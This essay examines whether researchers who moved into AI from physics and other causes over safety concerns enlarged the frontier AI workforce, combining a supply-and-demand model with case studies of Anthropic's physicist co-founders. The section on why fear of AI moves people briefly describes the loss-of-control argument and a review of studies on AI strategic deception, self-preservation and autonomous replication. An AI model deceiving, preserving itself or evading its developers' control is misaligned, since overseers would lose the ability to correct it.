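# Researchers who moved into AI from physics, other sciences and other causes because of safety concerns

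## What it would mean for newcomers to enlarge the AI workforce

Since about 2014, physicists, neuroscientists and people from charity and global development work have moved into artificial intelligence (AI) research. Some moved because they had come to believe advanced AI was dangerous, and others because a company founded over safety concerns offered them a way into the field. Such a move by someone trained or employed in another discipline, cause or career is a field switch. Field switches are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they enlarged the workforce behind the most capable AI systems.

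When a physicist who has just finished a doctorate and worries about where AI is heading takes a job at a lab that presents itself as the careful one, that lab gains a worker. Whether frontier AI as a whole gains one depends on what the physicist would have done otherwise and what happens to the other people who wanted the job.

### Frontier labs and the two kinds of work inside them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI systems that are among the most capable of their day. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic led the field in the summer of 2024, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024) by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A lab first trains a very large neural network on huge amounts of data, a step called pretraining. It then trains the network further, to follow instructions or work through problems in stages, and sells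 access to the result. A safety-branded lab is a frontier lab that says reducing the risks of AI is a main reason it exists. Anthropic is the clearest example.

Capabilities work makes AI systems more able. 80,000 Hours judged in 2024 that building larger models with more data and computing power sped up the field more than work after pretraining, such as fine-tuning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has since found that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although larger training runs still help. An engineer who joined a lab to fine-tune chatbots therefore now contributes more to capabilities than the 2024 advice implied.

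Safety work aims to make AI systems less dangerous. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a network) and evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies).

A single researcher may advance both safety and capabilities at once. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, and it helps developers control their models. It also made the models far more useful and so, 80,000 Hours concedes, arguably sped up the whole field. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging such work by whether it improves safety relative to general capability, and counting any general gain as a side effect,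 a "capabilities externality". This is difficult to measure because scores on some safety benchmarks rise along with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can then present a more capable model as a safer one.

The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* takes a harsher view, arguing that the great majority of safety work at the labs either makes further scaling possible or supplies an excuse for it. On that view, a newcomer's job title hardly matters, and every hire counts as an addition to capabilities work. 80,000 Hours takes a less sweeping position. It thinks that some lab jobs reduce risk on balance but that the overwhelming majority speed AI up.

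### Why fear of AI would move anyone into it

The argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic is roughly that a system competently pursuing almost any goal would benefit from more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference. If its goal differs from what its developers intended, and it is capable enough to evade their control, they may be unable to correct it, perhaps permanently.

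In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a description of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Several studies found worrying behaviour, but mostly in artificial settings, and none scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers only systems available by mid-2025. People who changed field in the 2010s had even less evidence, and moved mainly because the argument persuaded them.

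Many of them met that argument through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and directs money and careers there. Its members choose among problems to work on, which they call cause areas. The website of 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, lists loss of control over AI in the same menu as factory farming, engineered pandemics and global health. Someone who began by working on malaria can therefore move to AI for the same purpose, after changing their estimate of where they can do the most good.

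People disagree about what someone who thinks AI is dangerous should do next. Such a person might stay away from the field, or might join a lab, either to work on safety with the best models or to help a careful company stay ahead of careless ones. 80,000 Hours takes both reasons for joining seriously but warns against jobs whose main effect is to speed AI up. Of the two, helping a careful company stay ahead is the reason that can lead a worried person to do capabilities work with a clear conscience.

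### Four outcomes for a newcomer

The effect of a choice is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which here means without the safety argument, safety-branded lab or training programme that brought the person in. Career advisers in effective altruism have long illustrated this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have performed most of them, the first has saved far fewer than 100 lives.

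Applied to the physicist, the idea separates four outcomes:

- The physicist would have entered frontier AI anyway, for the science or the salary. The safety-branded lab changed only the employer. This is reshuffling: different people at different labs, with the total unchanged.
- The physicist would have stayed out but for safety, and does safety work.
- The physicist would have stayed out but for safety, and does capabilities work.
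- The physicist took a seat that somebody else would have filled, and that person left frontier work. This is displacement.

Displacement can accompany any of the other outcomes, since it concerns a different person. A physicist who came only because of safety may still have taken a job that would have gone to an engineer who came for the money. But a rejection doesn't prove that the engineer was displaced from frontier work. The engineer may get a job at a rival lab, whose second choice then goes to a third lab, and so on until a lab creates an extra post or a candidate gives up on frontier work. The effect on the size of the workforce is the net addition, meaning the number of people in frontier AI work beyond those who would have been there anyway.

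### From arrivals to extra workers

The accounting takes two steps, one about the newcomers and one about everybody else.

The first step is to calculate the supply shift, S, which is the number of staff drawn in by safety concerns multiplied by the share of them who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. If safety concerns drew in 250 people and 40% of them would have stayed out, S is 100. Because the comparison is with frontier AI as a whole, a physicist who turned down Google DeepMind to join Anthropic adds nothing to S, even if their safety concerns were sincere.

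The second step is to work out how many workers those 100 people add once the labour market has adjusted. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), 80,000 Hours answered the general version of this question with the textbook model of supply and demand. When more people want the jobs, pay ends up slightly lower than it would have been, so labs hire more people and some other workers go elsewhere.

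Two quantities govern the result. The elasticity of labour demand, e_d, is the percentage by which labs expand the number of people they want to employ when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of labour supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work shrinks when pay falls by 1%. Both are sizes here, with minus signs dropped. Let L be the workforce before the newcomers arrive and let p be the fraction by which pay falls. Then:

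1. Labs add e_d × p × L jobs, and other workers give up e_s × p × L jobs.
2. Pay stops falling when those jobs together hold all the newcomers: (e_d + e_s) × p × L = S.
3. The workforce therefore grows by e_d × p × L = **S × e_d / (e_d + e_s)**.

If 10,000 people work at frontier labs, both elasticities equal 1 and S is 100, pay falls by 0.5 per cent. Labs create 50 extra jobs and 50 other people leave or never come, so the 100 newcomers enlarge the workforce by 50. The increase is 50 whenever the two elasticities are equal. It rises to 80 if demand is four times as elastic as supply, and falls to 20 if supply is four times as elastic as demand.

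The claim that newcomers enlarge the AI workforce is about their average effect. No lab cuts salaries because one physicist applied, and most single arrivals change nothing, but occasionally one changes a decision about a budget or a job offer. If 1,000 arrivals together create 500 jobs, each creates half a job on average.

Economists use the same algebra for immigration. *Do Immigrants Take American Jobs?* (Angrist, 2024) derives it from Johnson's 1980 model and adds a correction for cases where newcomers already form a large part of the workforce. If their share is φ, the formula uses e_s × (1 − φ) in place of e_s, because only the other workers respond to lower pay. If the elasticities are equal and newcomers make up one fifth of the workforce, another 100 arrivals add about 56 workers instead of 50.

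Angrist also lists the model's assumptions, which fit AI unevenly. The first is that newcomers will work at any wage, which is more believable of people who moved into AI out of concern about safety than of most job-seekers. The second is that newcomers and existing staff are interchangeable, which is doubtful for a physicist with an unusual skill. The third is that newcomers bring no capital and create no demand, which is false of a researcher whose results persuade investors to pay for larger training runs.

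### Full seats and open doors

At one extreme of the formula, the number of seats is fixed, so e_d is zero and the workforce does not grow. 80,000 Hours gives the example of training places for British doctors and barristers, where one more applicant changes who gets in but not how many. A lab with a headcount cap works the same way until somebody raises the cap. The people left out wanted the job and could not get it, rather than deciding against it because pay had fallen. *Modeling the Displacement of Native Workers by Immigrants* includes this kind of rationing in a model of hiring and finds that newcomers displace more of the existing workers when jobs are scarce.

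At the other extreme, a lab hires everyone good enough, so demand is perfectly elastic and 100 newcomers become 100 extra workers. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls this threshold hiring and cites the trading firm Jane Street, which he says takes as many qualified people as it can find. In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that somebody has to set the threshold. As a field fills up, each further hire is worth less, so firms raise the threshold and the result gradually moves back towards ordinary supply and demand. That seems right over several years. Kuhn's picture may be better over a single hiring season, and a lab that doubles its staff every year may never reach the point where Christiano's objection applies.

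The evidence for frontier labs is mixed. 80,000 Hours thinks their high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is a bottleneck, which would put the answer nearer to 100. It had already argued in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that a skilled job often stays empty when the chosen candidate declines. But good programmers can take their skills to many other industries, which makes supply elastic and lowers the number. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, also replying to Kuhn, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 jobs for each person who enters a field. That range is too wide to settle much, but it excludes both slogans, "someone else would have done it" and "one more person doing it".

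Headcount is also an imperfect measure of a workforce's output. The candidate who gets the offer is usually somewhat better than the runner-up, so a hire may raise output even without raising headcount.

### Founders create seats

Someone who founds a lab, unlike someone who joins one, raises money and creates posts that would not otherwise have existed, which increases demand for workers and raises pay. Let X be the number of these posts, L the size of the workforce, p the proportional rise in pay, and e_s and e_d the elasticities of labour supply and demand. The rise in pay draws e_s × p × L people into the field and leads other labs to cut e_d × p × L jobs. The new entrants and the workers from those labs together fill the X posts, so the workforce grows by **X × e_s / (e_d + e_s)**.

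At equal elasticities, a founder who opens 100 posts adds 50 workers to the field and leaves rival labs with 50 fewer. The fraction of newcomers who enlarge the workforce and the fraction of new posts that do so always sum to one, so when one is higher the other is lower. If supply is four times as elastic as demand, so that outsiders enter easily, 100 newcomers add 20 workers and 100 new posts add 80. If supply is instead a quarter as elastic as demand, because talent is scarce and slow to respond to pay, the newcomers add 80 and the new lab mostly poaches. So if safety-minded hires mattered a great deal because talent was the bottleneck, founders added few people, at least through pay.

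A safety-branded lab can avoid the trade-off by attracting new people to fill its posts. Suppose that it opens 100 new posts (X) and that its reputation draws in 100 people (S) who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. The workforce then grows by (S × e_d + X × e_s) / (e_d + e_s), which is 100 whatever the elasticities of demand (e_d) and supply (e_s). Pay does not change and nobody is displaced. This is the case in which safety concerns enlarge the workforce most directly, but it requires both posts that no other company would have funded and people who would not have joined any other company. If the investors would have put the same money into a competitor, X shrinks towards zero.

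### What evidence would fill in the terms

Surveys could show how many staff were drawn by safety concerns, as could application essays if labs released them. Estimating X requires funding records, headcounts and a judgement about where the money would otherwise have gone. The elasticities are harder to estimate because doing so requires an event that shifts supply but not demand, or the reverse, and in AI the same breakthrough tends to attract both graduates and investors. Even in well-studied occupations, the estimates vary widely.

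The answer depends most on the share of newcomers who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, and the usual evidence for that share is what people later said about themselves. There are good reasons to discount such accounts. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compared the results of randomised experiments on three American labour-market programmes with participants' own answers about whether the programme had helped them. The answers were essentially unrelated to the experimental results in two of the programmes and modestly related in the third. Participants seemed to rely on rough proxies, such as how well they were doing afterwards. A physicist who has prospered at an AI lab may similarly credit the lab's mission with drawing them into the field.

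Faulty memory also distorts what people report about their past. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, followed 198 people who tried to start a business and gave up. The chance of success they later recalled having seen at the outset was on average 18.5 percentage points lower than the one they had given while still trying. People misremember simpler facts too. Cronin, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Factors influencing specialty choice and the effect of recall bias*, surveyed Irish medical graduates twice, about 18 months apart. Of the 121 who said that their choice of specialty had not changed, 22 had named a different one in the first survey. That study tested memory of the choice itself. Remembered reasons are harder to check, and there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

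The errors could push S in either direction. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* reports that when people recalled earlier ratings of their working life, their answers were closer to their present state than to their original ratings. By that logic, staff at a safety-branded lab would tend to remember safety as having mattered more than it did, which inflates S. But someone who has watched AI become a giant industry may feel that he would have joined it eventually anyway, which deflates S.

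Personal histories are still useful. *Can Retrospective Reports Provide Accurate Job History Information?* observes, in a summary of research on memory, that people generally report events in their own lives reliably. A recollection of who worked where and when therefore deserves more trust than a recollection of why. Documents from before the move, such as a blog post, a competing job offer or a grant application for a different career, deserve even more trust. The best comparison would be with people who narrowly missed an offer from a safety-branded lab, since the jobs they took next are a fair guide to what the successful candidates would have done without an offer.

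## The physicists who joined OpenAI and founded Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, joined OpenAI in 2019 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2016, while he was still a full-time professor, a charitable funder asked him how to persuade physicists to work on the risks of AI. Kaplan expected this to be difficult. The funder later published notes of the conversation, which are a rare record of a researcher's views from before he switched fields.

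Two of his co-founders also came from physics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned a physics degree and then a doctorate in biophysics, and Sam McCandlish worked on quantum gravity. The dates of their moves are mostly clear, but their reasons are less so. Concern about safety seems to explain what they did in AI better than why they entered it.

### Dario Amodei entered AI through biology

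Amodei studied physics because he wanted to understand the universe, and at first AI seemed to him like science fiction. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, he says this changed near the end of his degree. He had been looking closely at Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He had also been reading Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who extrapolates such trends to machines as intelligent as people. He came to think that AI would advance, but he could not see how to work on it. He was not excited by the fashionable method of the time, the support vector machine, which sorts data into classes by finding the boundary that best separates them. He chose graduate school in neuroscience instead, because a brain was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could study.

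A profile in the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025) gives a different reason. It says Amodei began graduate school at Princeton in theoretical physics and turned to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. The illness had killed about half of those who had it, but within four years a medical breakthrough made it curable in 95% of cases. Amodei studied the retina, where he had a chance of understanding what every cell in a population of neurons was doing, and co-invented a better sensor for recording their signals. He then went to Stanford to study proteins in and around tumours. The problems there seemed to him "beyond human scale" because they would need hundreds or thousands of researchers, and machine learning seemed like the only technology that could fill the gap.

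The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can read Kurzweil as an undergraduate and still turn to biology because of a death in the family. But in the 2023 interview Amodei leaves out Stanford and goes straight from graduate school to AI, and someone who only wanted to study intelligence would be unlikely to move from the retina to cancer proteins. His work at Stanford, which came before the switch to AI, is better evidence than either account, and it suggests that the medical motive was real. Amodei describes no fear of AI at this stage in either account, and if anything he came to AI because he wanted science to go faster.

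Only companies had the money for the kind of AI research Amodei had in mind. He considered founding a startup and was leaning towards Google when Andrew Ng, who had a $100 million budget from the Chinese search company Baidu, got in touch. Ng's team was unsure how to judge an application from a biologist, but Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014 and worked on speech recognition. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls noticing there, with beginner's luck, that the models kept improving as he made them larger, gave them more data and trained them for longer.

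Amodei was among the leading researchers Elon Musk invited to the dinner in Menlo Park that led to OpenAI's founding. He considered joining but felt unsure about such a new organisation, and went to Google's AI group, Google Brain, instead.

He became interested in safety at Google. He and Chris Olah, who had the desk next to his, worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), a paper that connected worries about AI, which people had usually discussed in the abstract, to the machine learning of the time. The founders discuss its origins in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic filmed in late 2024. Transcripts of the film do not name the speakers, but what they say about themselves often identifies them. Amodei recalls starting the paper partly to avoid another project, which he has since forgotten. Another founder, evidently Olah, calls the paper almost a political project.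 Few people in the field took safety seriously, so he spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing, and the team looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. He thinks that the list of problems has not held up especially well, but that the paper did establish that there was something real to discuss.

After ten months at Google, Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and began working on safety. Concern about safety plausibly explains why he changed employers and what he chose to work on, but not why he entered AI, because he had already worked at two companies that hired him for other reasons. He would have been in the field anyway, so he doesn't count toward the increase in AI researchers due to safety concerns.

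### What Kaplan told Open Philanthropy in 2016

Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, interviewed Kaplan on 24 May 2016. Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders of effective altruism. Kaplan was an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, and his work was far from machine learning. He had written his Harvard doctorate on holography, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. Holography in physics is the idea that a theory with gravity in some region of space can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary.

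Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016) summarizes his main points. He said that physicists who leave academia are typically looking for one or more of three things: better pay than a postdoctoral post offers, more practical work, and a clearer or more direct benefit to the world. AI could offer better pay, since labs such as Google's paid competitively. But he thought it would be hard to convince physicists that research on the risks of AI, as opposed to computer science or software engineering in general, was a field where they could have a large impact.

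His reasons concerned how physicists would see the work more than whether the risk was real. Physicists mostly did not regard such work as important by default. They knew too little about the field to engage with the technical arguments, and they might not think learning more was worth their time. They had also watched people promote particular subfields based on results that later proved false or misread, so a research agenda, a stack of papers and a few credible supporters would not impress them. They might also wonder why anyone was recruiting physicists rather than computer scientists.

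Recruiting physicists was also hard to time. Undergraduates and new graduate students were the most open to changing course, but it was hard to tell which of them were talented. Postdocs had a track record but were less likely to want a change. Junior physicists also had reason to hide any thought of leaving the field. Kaplan said senior physicists might come to a meeting and pass the word to their students, but were unlikely to move themselves.

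One idea for getting around these obstacles was a two-day conference on AI safety. It could bring together a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones, or an initial meeting could win over some senior people, who would then lend their credibility to a later meeting for juniors. A similar event held by Google as one of its research days, which drew a few hundred scientists, might recruit well. The fairly modest goal was to let physicists who were already thinking of leaving know that somebody would offer them a fellowship, a scholarship while they studied machine learning, an introduction or a job interview. Kaplan warned that a conference meant to recruit people from one field into another was very uncommon and might look strange. It could also fail because too few people came, or because those who came didn't take the subject seriously.

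Kaplan was sceptical of ordinary grants. Scientists tend to apply for money that lets them continue roughly what they were doing, and they rarely change direction because of an award. If a physicist renames an existing project to suit a funder, the field gains almost no extra work. Kaplan thought sums in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars could make a difference. He cited Jim Simons, of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as a comparison. Simons was giving theoretical physics roughly $10 million a year. He was offering groups of professors $2.5 million a year for four to seven years, a total of $10 million to $17.5 million, to create or revive a subfield. The professors could hire postdocs and run summer schools, and their field would gain a reputation as a place with jobs and money.

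The cheapest proposal was a summer programme for undergraduates in their last two years, mainly from computer science but possibly from mathematics or physics. Kaplan thought it could be influential if it led clearly to jobs in machine learning and was prestigious enough to look good on a résumé.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy went on to run any of these schemes for physicists. In *Building Anthropic*, peers play a part in how Kaplan and McCandlish came to AI, but recruiting conferences, grants and summer schools do not. Kaplan had briefly mentioned the role of peers to Karnofsky. He said physicists rarely received unsolicited offers from other fields and had no standard place to look for jobs outside physics, so they often found them through their peers. A company that wanted physicists, he suggested, would probably do best to hire a few young ones and then recruit through their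 friends.

### Why Kaplan moved three years later

In 2016, Kaplan knew the case for AI safety well enough to advise a funder on how to present it. He was also a friend of Amodei's and recalls discussing "Concrete Problems" with him, but he stayed in physics. LabIndex's *Jared Kaplan* lists him at Johns Hopkins from 2012 and at OpenAI from 2019, which fits his recollection of having been a professor for about six years.

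This delay is probably the best evidence about his motives, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how he felt. If the safety argument had been enough to make him go, he could have gone in 2016. People sometimes take a few years to accept an argument, and a professor with students and grants can't leave overnight, but the safety argument changed much less between 2016 and 2019 than the models did.

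Kaplan has given different reasons for working on AI on different occasions. In *Building Anthropic*, he says in a jokey tone that he had been doing physics for a long time, got bored, and wanted to spend more time with his friends. One of the others objects that Amodei must have pitched the idea to him. Amodei says that he never pitched it explicitly, but kept showing Kaplan results from AI models and pointing out how general they were, until Kaplan agreed that he was probably right.

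Later in the same film, a founder who describes himself as a physics professor, and so must be Kaplan, gives a more serious answer. He had become convinced that AI's impact was on a very steep trajectory, and he wanted to join people he trusted in building an institution that would try to make AI go well. This is the closest he comes to a safety motive. But he is explaining why the group founded a company, and the motive explains starting Anthropic better than it explains leaving physics two years earlier.

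Other interviews emphasize Kaplan's curiosity or the importance of AI. The Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023) presents his move as a search for answers to fundamental questions about intelligence and the mind, though this is the podcast's own description and sounds like publicity. He gave his plainest explanation in January 2026, in Wolchover's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2026). He told her he started working on AI because it seemed plausible that it would progress faster than almost any field in the history of science. He said it would be "the most important thing to happen while we're alive", so it was obvious that he should work on it. He does not mention safety in the passage.

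Kaplan's omission of safety is limited evidence about his motives. Wolchover was writing about the state of particle physics and quotes only a few sentences from him. He also has good reason now to remember AI's importance as having been obvious, since he gives about even odds that AI will mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. Still, he co-founded the lab best known for its concern with safety, and someone in his position would usually be tempted to say that safety brought him in, so his giving another reason is some evidence that it did not.

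Boredom is also a plausible motive. Particle physics was in a slump. The Large Hadron Collider had found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the further particles that many theorists had expected. Adam Falkowski, a particle physicist in Paris, told Wolchover that he had seen talented postdocs leave for other research areas or for jobs in data science. Kaplan's situation was somewhat different. He had a faculty job and was not forced out, and as a student he had helped start a line of work on particle collisions that Falkowski still considers lively. He may also have risked less than a postdoc would have, since the Hertz Foundation still lists him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins.

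He was also an exception to his own 2016 forecast that established physicists would be unlikely to change careers, since by 2019 he was an established physicist and had changed his. His reason was partly on his list, if AI's expected importance counts as a clearer impact on the world. But he was thinking of the impact of AI in general, rather than that of research on its risks.

Kaplan would probably have entered AI without the safety argument, though it might have taken longer and he might have gone somewhere else. His main reason seems to have been the belief that AI would matter enormously, and friendship seems to have settled when and where he went. The best argument that safety concerns brought him into AI is indirect. Amodei was at OpenAI because of safety and had started a safety team there, which gave Kaplan a friend's team to join. Without safety, Amodei might have stayed at Google,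 but he could have shown Kaplan impressive results from there as well, and Google was hiring. Safety concerns seem more likely to have changed where Kaplan worked in AI than to have brought him into the field, though this is fairly uncertain.

### McCandlish and the circle of friends

McCandlish's reasons for moving from physics to AI are less clear, as neither of the profiles cited here gives one. According to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, he studied physics and mathematics at Brandeis University and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford, where he worked on quantum gravity and tensor networks, a way of representing complicated quantum states as webs of smaller pieces. He was then a postdoc at Boston University in the Simons Bootstrap Collaboration. At OpenAI he was a research lead on the safety team and built a group to study how machine learning behaves as it scales. NeuronFeed's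 *Sam McCandlish* dates his time there from 2018 to 2020, though NeuronFeed is an aggregator and so not the most reliable source.

The Boston post belonged to a collaboration of the kind Kaplan had described when advising Karnofsky, in which Simons's money let professors hire postdocs and made a subfield look full of opportunity. The money gave a young theorist a job in physics, but he left the field, apparently because of a conversation with friends.

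Kaplan says in the film that he thinks he helped recruit McCandlish. The next speaker, apparently McCandlish, remembers somebody who said he had "created a good bubble" at OpenAI and now wanted to get Tom back, presumably the engineer Tom Brown. If McCandlish did start in 2018, Kaplan was steering people towards OpenAI before the year he is supposed to have joined. Either one of the dates is slightly wrong or Kaplan began working with the lab while he was still mainly a physicist.

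A founder who may also be McCandlish recalls visiting Amodei's office just before they began to work together, and leaving with the feeling that AI was much more serious than he had realised. The explanation he heard was about how much computing power goes into a model, and how that and the number of parameters compare with the number of neurons in a brain. He describes learning that AI might work, rather than becoming worried about safety. *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of notes on the film from the forum LessWrong, identifies McCandlish as a speaker at about the point where someone calls safety a solvable problem that will take an enormous amount of effort. The remark is probably his, but he made it as a co-founder of Anthropic, some six years after the switch, so it is weak evidence of why he moved into AI.

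He did join the safety team, but this is only weak evidence that he cared about safety. The same team did OpenAI's research on scaling, which would have attracted a physicist who cared only about the science. Of these three men, he is the easiest to imagine in another career, perhaps a second postdoc and then a job in finance or data science, though that may only be because so little is known about him.

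Kaplan, Amodei and Olah were friends well before any of them worked on AI. Kaplan remembers spending time with Amodei in graduate school, when Amodei had a plan, which he called something like Project Vannevar, for doing science in a way that advanced the public good. Both held Hertz Foundation fellowships, which may be how they met, since Kaplan was at Harvard and Amodei at Princeton. Olah met them when he was 19, on his first visit to the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks they were postdocs at the time. Amodei's sister Daniela had worked under Greg Brockman at the payments company Stripe, and she introduced him to her brother when Brockman was starting OpenAI.

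In 2016, Karnofsky asked Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, how to bring physicists into AI safety. Fortune (2025) reports that Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and that Anthropic, whose president is his wife, Daniela Amodei, later hired him.

These cases are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The physicists heard about what the models could do and worries about where they might lead through the same friendships, often from the same person, so it is hard to say which persuaded them. The three cases are also not independent, because much of the chain goes back to Baidu hiring the biologist, which had nothing to do with safety. If Baidu had turned down the biologist's application in 2014, Kaplan would have had no friend in the field showing him results, and McCandlish might never have heard about the bubble.

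### Believing in AI came before fearing it

Safety and importance may be connected motives, as Kaplan suggests in Anthropic's film. When he came to AI from physics, researchers seemed to him to be scarred by the AI winter, a long period when the field failed to deliver and funding dried up, and they avoided ambitious claims about what AI could become. He thinks they avoided talking about safety for the same reason, since worrying about AI requires first believing that it could be really powerful. Physicists had an advantage, he says, because they are arrogant and used to thinking in grand schemes.

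Jack Clark, another co-founder, similarly told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology and assumed it would work, and that anyone who assumes this will find it hard not to worry about safety.

If that is right, a single belief gave them reasons both to join the field and to fear it. Kaplan's statement in *Quanta* implies that he would have joined even if he had thought AI just as powerful but harmless. Amodei joined in 2014 with high hopes for AI and no recorded worries. None of these three physicists found AI scientifically dull but joined out of duty because they thought it dangerous.

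The pattern may be wider. Near the end of the film, one of the founders says that people often join Anthropic out of curiosity about AI as a science, and that the progress they see there then convinces them that somebody needs to make it safe. These staff are the most likely to misremember safety as their reason for joining.

### Leaving OpenAI to found a new lab

Safety concerns better explain the group's next decision, which was to leave OpenAI. By 2020 Amodei was leading the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model, with more than half of the company's computing power at his disposal. But he did not control when OpenAI released its models, how it deployed them, whom it employed or what it said in public. He and his allies disagreed with the leadership about all of these, and Clark told Big Technology that they spent half their time trying to convince other people of their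 views. In December 2020 a group including Amodei, his sister, Clark and Olah left.

Some people at OpenAI saw Amodei's emphasis on safety as a way of gaining control of the company. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, since someone who thinks that a technology is dangerous and that his bosses cannot be trusted with it will naturally want more say. Amodei's own complaint was largely about trust. He says that a company's leaders have to be sincere and want to make the world better, or else their staff are only contributing to something bad.

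One founder says in the film that he was reluctant to leave OpenAI because he did not know whether more AI labs would be good for the world. He argued for a long time that the group should set up a nonprofit that did only safety research. He says he gave way once they had been honest about the constraints. The main constraint was presumably money, since Midha recalls Amodei asking him for $500 million at about this time.

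A nonprofit of that kind would have made a clearer case for safety but a much weaker one for a net addition to jobs in AI. By founding a company that trained its own large models, the three physicists created jobs as well as filling them, so it matters whether their investors would have paid for similar jobs elsewhere. Amodei's pitch was that his team could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost, a claim that might have attracted the same investors to any capable lab. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and an early investor, says he had almost no data and decided based on the people. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX reportedly invested $500 million, and Amodei describes its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as bullish on AI and interested in safety. FTX's money is the most likely to have depended on Anthropic's mission, though an investor who simply expected AI to boom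 could have invested elsewhere.

If the founders had not left OpenAI, they would most likely have continued similar work there. Their departure moved some of the field's most productive people from one lab to another, and any addition to the workforce came from the hiring that followed.

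## The scaling-law research those physicists did

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Between 2018 and 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei worked with colleagues at OpenAI to find such formulas for language models, and labs then used them to decide how large to make their next models. This is the physicists' most concrete contribution to AI, and they have since described it as safety work. Two groups outside OpenAI published similar laws first, so the physicists' work is unusually easy to compare with what other people were doing.

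### How large a batch is worth using

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. At each step, a computer measures how wrong the network's predictions are, a quantity called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how to change every parameter so that the loss falls fastest. Using the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so the computer uses a sample, called a batch. Many machines can process parts of a batch at the same time, so a lab with enough machines can finish training sooner by using larger batches, if this reduces the number of steps needed.

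By 2018 it was known that the largest useful batch differed between tasks. It was tens of thousands of pictures for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and millions of observations for agents learning to play the video game Dota 2. Researchers mostly found these limits by trial and error. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to predict them.

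The idea resembles the reasoning behind an opinion poll. If nearly all voters agree, a small sample gives the right answer and a larger one adds little, but if they are divided the pollster needs many more. In training, each example gives its own estimate of the gradient, and the gradient noise scale measures how much those estimates disagree:

**B_noise ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²**

Here |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the parameters. A fuller version also accounts for the curvature of the loss, but the two usually differ only by a small constant factor. A step with batch size B achieves a fraction 1 / (1 + B_noise/B) of the greatest improvement possible in a single step.

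Suppose the noise scale is 10,000. A batch of 1,000 achieves about 9% of the greatest possible improvement and a batch of 10,000 achieves 50%, so using ten times the data gives 5.5 times the progress. A batch of 100,000 achieves 91%, so another tenfold increase gives less than twice the progress.

Over a whole training run, the same reasoning gives a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples processed, E:

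**(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1**

S_min is the fewest training steps that could reach a given loss, and E_min is the fewest training examples. A lab can balance the two by training at the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, which takes twice the minimum of each.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction by training models at many batch sizes and measuring where the returns fell off. For ImageNet, the average noise scale was 30,000 and the measured limit was 15,000. For a language model, the figures were 150,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some predictions were much worse. For a network that compressed pictures of house numbers, the noise scale was 2 and the measured limit was 40, and for one-against-one Dota the figures were 300,000 and 3 million. But the limits ranged over about six orders of magnitude, so even a rough prediction was useful. McCandlish and colleagues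 acknowledged "many unfounded assumptions" in their derivation, but showed that the formula works anyway.

The title page lists Kaplan at both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI in December 2018, and McCandlish as an OpenAI Fellow. Kaplan was therefore already working with OpenAI while he was a professor, which explains how he could recruit McCandlish before his own official start in 2019.

### Power laws in size, data and compute

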